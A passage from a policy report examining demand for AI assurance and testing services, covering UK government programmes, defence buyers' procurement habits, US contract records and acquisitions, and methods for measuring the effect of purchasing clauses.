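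Many British companies also know little about the kinds of evidence American agencies request. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders for DSIT, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and 94% with performance testing, but only 37% with model cards and 35% with red-teaming. Companies rarely budget for a service they have never heard of, so naming one in a contract clause might be enough to create some demand.

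### What British policy has delivered

In 2024 DSIT planned to build a self-assessment tool called AI Management Essentials and hoped to write it into government procurement policy in the medium term. It is unclear whether this has happened. The tool would have asked companies about their own management practices, so even if contracts had required it, it would have been more like the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet than an outside test.

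The UK government set out a broader programme in its September 2025 roadmap, which focuses on improving the supply of assurance. The government decided against accrediting assurance firms immediately because the market was too young, and chose to build an assurance profession first. The table shows the main commitments and their progress.

| Commitment | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
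| A consortium to develop an assurance profession | Launched in June 2026, with the computing institute BCS in the chair |
| A code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assessors need | Tasks for the consortium's first year |
| An £11 million fund for new assurance methods, open for applications from spring 2026 | Unclear whether any firm has received money |
| A Centre for AI Measurement, which the government announced in January 2026 | £10.5 million contract in place; launch event planned for November 10 |

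Most of the £11 million fund may have gone to the centre. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which will run the centre, calls it a "cornerstone" of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* also describes it as part of the fund. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records a four-year contract worth £10.5 million, awarded to NPL without competition. If all of that came out of the fund, £500,000 would be left for everyone else. With value added tax, the contract costs £12.6 million, more than the whole fund, so the government may be paying for some of it from another budget.

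The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), last updated in late July, lists no firms that have won awards. Companies may still benefit through NPL's Centre for AI Measurement, whose contract includes helping industry develop and check new assurance products. According to the programme for NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, attendees would hear about "future funding and support opportunities".

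These measures are mostly subsidies. They make it cheaper to invent a test, but a start-up that builds one with a grant still needs customers when the grant runs out. According to the roadmap itself, market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak.

The government has done less as a customer. In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether DSIT had assessed the use of independent security assurance and red-team requirements in public purchases of AI. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister mentioned no such assessment, but cited a new European security standard for AI, general security terms in government contracts, and independent red-teaming of critical government assets. The government was still "considering" what to do about checks of specific products.

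The UK government has acted as an early customer for AI itself. In December 2026 it awarded the first two contracts under a scheme to buy research and development from British AI companies. EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026) reports that Arondite received £3.1 million for AI that works in difficult frontline conditions, and Doubleword received £2 million to make models cheaper to run. Neither contract appears to be for assurance, but the government could buy tests the same way.

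### Why defence and security buyers want assurance but buy little of it

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and the police should be among the best customers for testing firms, because a mistake by their AI can kill someone or send an innocent person to prison. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines how these organisations approach assurance. It draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, conducted between August and October 2025, so it is more useful for explaining buyers' behaviour than for measuring it.

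Buyers wanted assurance mainly because they feared serious errors and needed to know whether AI would give them an advantage over an enemy. They also wanted to check vendors' claims, since several interviewees thought vendors could not judge their own products impartially. The Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, also mattered because they gave officials and suppliers a common starting point, although interviewees wanted more detail. This is modest evidence that a written requirement can create interest in assurance before it is specific enough to test.

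Interest in assurance did not always lead to outside contracts. Some intelligence agencies adopted AI before there were many firms to test it, so they trained their own staff and now buy outside tools only for specialised tasks. One of them, GCHQ, released its software for managing model records to the public for free. The armed forces have fewer AI specialists, and several interviewees called outside help "critical" there. The police paid for independent tests of live facial recognition by NPL, a government laboratory, which subcontracted part of the work to a private company.

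Slow purchasing and short contracts hold suppliers back. One official told Karner and colleagues that "you can't develop and buy models the same way as tanks", because the military would then get only one model a decade. Much of the funding for autonomous systems in British defence will not arrive until 2027. Suppliers hesitate to build a product for a pilot that may not lead to further work.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a start-up would have to spend £150,000 on a test for military drones, and the Army offers £100,000 for a pilot. A follow-on contract would bring £200,000 in profit. The start-up would lose £50,000 on the pilot, so it needs at least a 25% chance of winning the follow-on contract to break even on average. It also has to pay its staff while it waits for the Army to decide. A large consultancy could take that risk more easily, even if its test were worse.

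Many buyers also don't know what to ask for. Interviewees used "assurance" for anything from a narrow technical test to a whole compliance process, and some officials may assume that any AI the government has bought has already been assured. Without a recognised certificate, buyers struggle to tell good suppliers from bad ones, and often adapt their own procedures instead. Their caution has some basis, since the World Privacy Forum, a research group that DSIT cites, found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic measures.

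Secrecy narrows the choice further. An outside firm may need staff with security clearance before it can see the data, and police forces tend to return to the same few vetted companies. Some officials prefer their own staff partly because they see existing procedures as "free resources". Staff salaries come from an existing budget, while paying a testing firm requires new approval.

One official suggested that the government could set the pass mark, have contractors and outside firms test against it, and check the results. This would create paid work as long as the government required an outside test and paid for enough of its own checks to catch lenient testers.

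### What American records show

In the United States, contract ceilings are easier to find than revenue figures. For example, the Pentagon's 2022 agreements for AI testing have a combined ceiling of $249 million, but its orders may total far less.

It is unclear how much US agencies or their vendors have paid for AI assurance, partly because most testing firms are private companies that don't have to publish their accounts. Total revenue also would not show how much a firm earned from AI assurance if it sells other products. Scale AI sells its own AI platform as well as tests, and HackerOne sells security testing for ordinary software as well as red-teaming for AI.

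The British figures give a very rough upper limit for the American market. Frontier Economics found that Britain's assurance market was larger than America's relative to the size of each economy. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, so the American market in early 2024 was probably worth less than £8 billion in GVA. That figure would include developers' own testing, and again does not show the government's share.

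Acquisitions show that the buyers expect private demand for some of this work. The network security company F5 said in September 2025 that it would pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, whose software attacks AI models to find their weaknesses and screens their inputs and outputs. Cisco had bought a similar company, Robust Intelligence, the year before. Acquisition prices reflect what the buyers hope to earn, mostly from companies that already use their security products, so they don't measure revenue from government contracts.

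The clearest example of income from a US procurement rule is in ordinary cybersecurity. Assessors for the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) had earned perhaps $29 million from certificates by February 2026. Defense contractors paid for these certificates because they expected the Pentagon to require an outside assessment, and no AI rule in force creates a comparable duty.

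### Who else is paying

Public purchasing is one of several reasons to buy assurance, but most of the British evidence is for the other reasons. DSIT names financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals as key customers for specialised assurance firms. Companies in these industries are used to proving that their products and procedures are safe. Most buyers told the consultants that they wanted to protect their reputations.

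Regulation also creates demand, including in other countries. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, attributes growing interest in assurance to wider use of AI and the need to meet standards of good governance. It also found that British customers increasingly had foreign laws in mind, including the EU's AI Act and New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools. If a London company buys a bias audit because of the New York law, the sale adds to the British market even though no British rule or public contract caused it.

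Investors and insurers may be starting to ask for evidence. According to techUK, investors now require it when they examine a company, and insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. Armilla AI's *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* describes how this demand could reinforce itself, with insurers charging lower premiums to companies that have had independent assessments. Both organizations have an interest in the market's growth, since techUK's members include assurance firms and Armilla sells AI insurance. Neither estimates how much is being spent.

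AI developers are the largest group of suppliers in the British count and also key customers. They would do some testing of their models even without outside pressure, because a chatbot that gives wrong answers loses users.

Public buyers appear less often in this evidence. TechUK reports that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, but it does not separate public teams from private ones.

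These sources of demand overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. Suppose a vendor buys a $60,000 bias audit that a European regulator, a bank and a county government all require. If any one of them dropped its requirement, the vendor would still buy the audit for the other two, so no single requirement adds demand on its own. If all three dropped their requirements, the auditor would lose the $60,000. A county's rule might therefore add no demand today but still protect the market if the others later relax theirs.

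### How someone could measure the effect of a clause

No study appears to have isolated the effect of public purchasing on spending for AI assurance. Simcoe and Toffel did something similar for green buildings by comparing cities with and without a purchasing policy, and researchers could adapt their approach to contracts.

The simplest method, comparing a testing firm's revenue before and after a clause takes effect, would overstate the clause's effect in a growing market because it would count sales the firm would have made anyway.

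A better method would compare contracts that contain GSA's clause with similar ones that don't. The illustration below has 40 contracts in each group and shows how much vendors spend on outside tests per contract.

| | Before the clause | After the clause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with the clause | $50,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Similar contracts without it | $50,000 | $65,000 | $15,000 |
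| Difference | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Spending rose by $15,000 per contract even where there was no clause, so the clause accounts for the other $25,000, or $1 million across the 40 contracts.

This estimate could be too high if contracting officers add the clause to their riskiest purchases first, because those vendors might have increased their testing anyway. It would be too low if vendors run one test and show the report to all their customers, because spending on contracts without the clause would rise as well. A researcher could reduce the second problem by comparing whole companies instead of contracts, for instance firms that sell mostly to the government with similar firms that sell mostly to banks.

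GSA's delays in adding the clause to the Schedule could help isolate the clause's effect, because orders placed shortly before a company accepts it should otherwise resemble those placed shortly afterwards. But vendors have known about the clause since March 2026, and some may have started testing before accepting it.

The suspension of CMMC could show how much demand for outside assessments depended on the requirement. If contractors kept buying assessments after July 2026, when the Pentagon stopped requiring them, they must have had another reason, such as a demand from a larger contractor. If almost all of the purchases stopped, the requirement had sustained the market. Assessment firms already have the booking records that would show whether purchases continued.

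The records needed to measure how much demand for AI assurance public buyers are responsible for mostly don't exist. Agencies could create them by asking vendors to price outside testing separately. Britain's annual *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, now run by BIST, already has figures on the industry for 2022 to 2025. A few extra questions about who bought assurance and why would show how much of the demand was due to public buyers.

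### The range the evidence allows

The formula earlier in this report put additional demand from US federal requirements at between $200,000 and $150 million a year. The market evidence can't replace the guesses in that formula, but the top figure now looks too high for 2026. That figure was based on the assumption that an assurance requirement applied to 60% of federal AI spending. The federal terms most likely to produce outside tests are in GSA's clause. By early December, the clause had been in force for less than seven weeks and had reached few orders on the Schedule. OMB's documentation rules apply more widely, but leading developers can meet them with documents they already have.

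If requirements that call for new work applied to 10% of federal AI spending in 2026, and the other guesses stayed the same, additional demand for the year would be between $200,000 and $25 million. The top figure is based on $10 billion in federal AI spending and equals only 0.25% of it. Tests that agencies order directly, including any under the Pentagon's 2022 agreements, would add to this demand, but without records of those orders, nobody outside the government can say how much.
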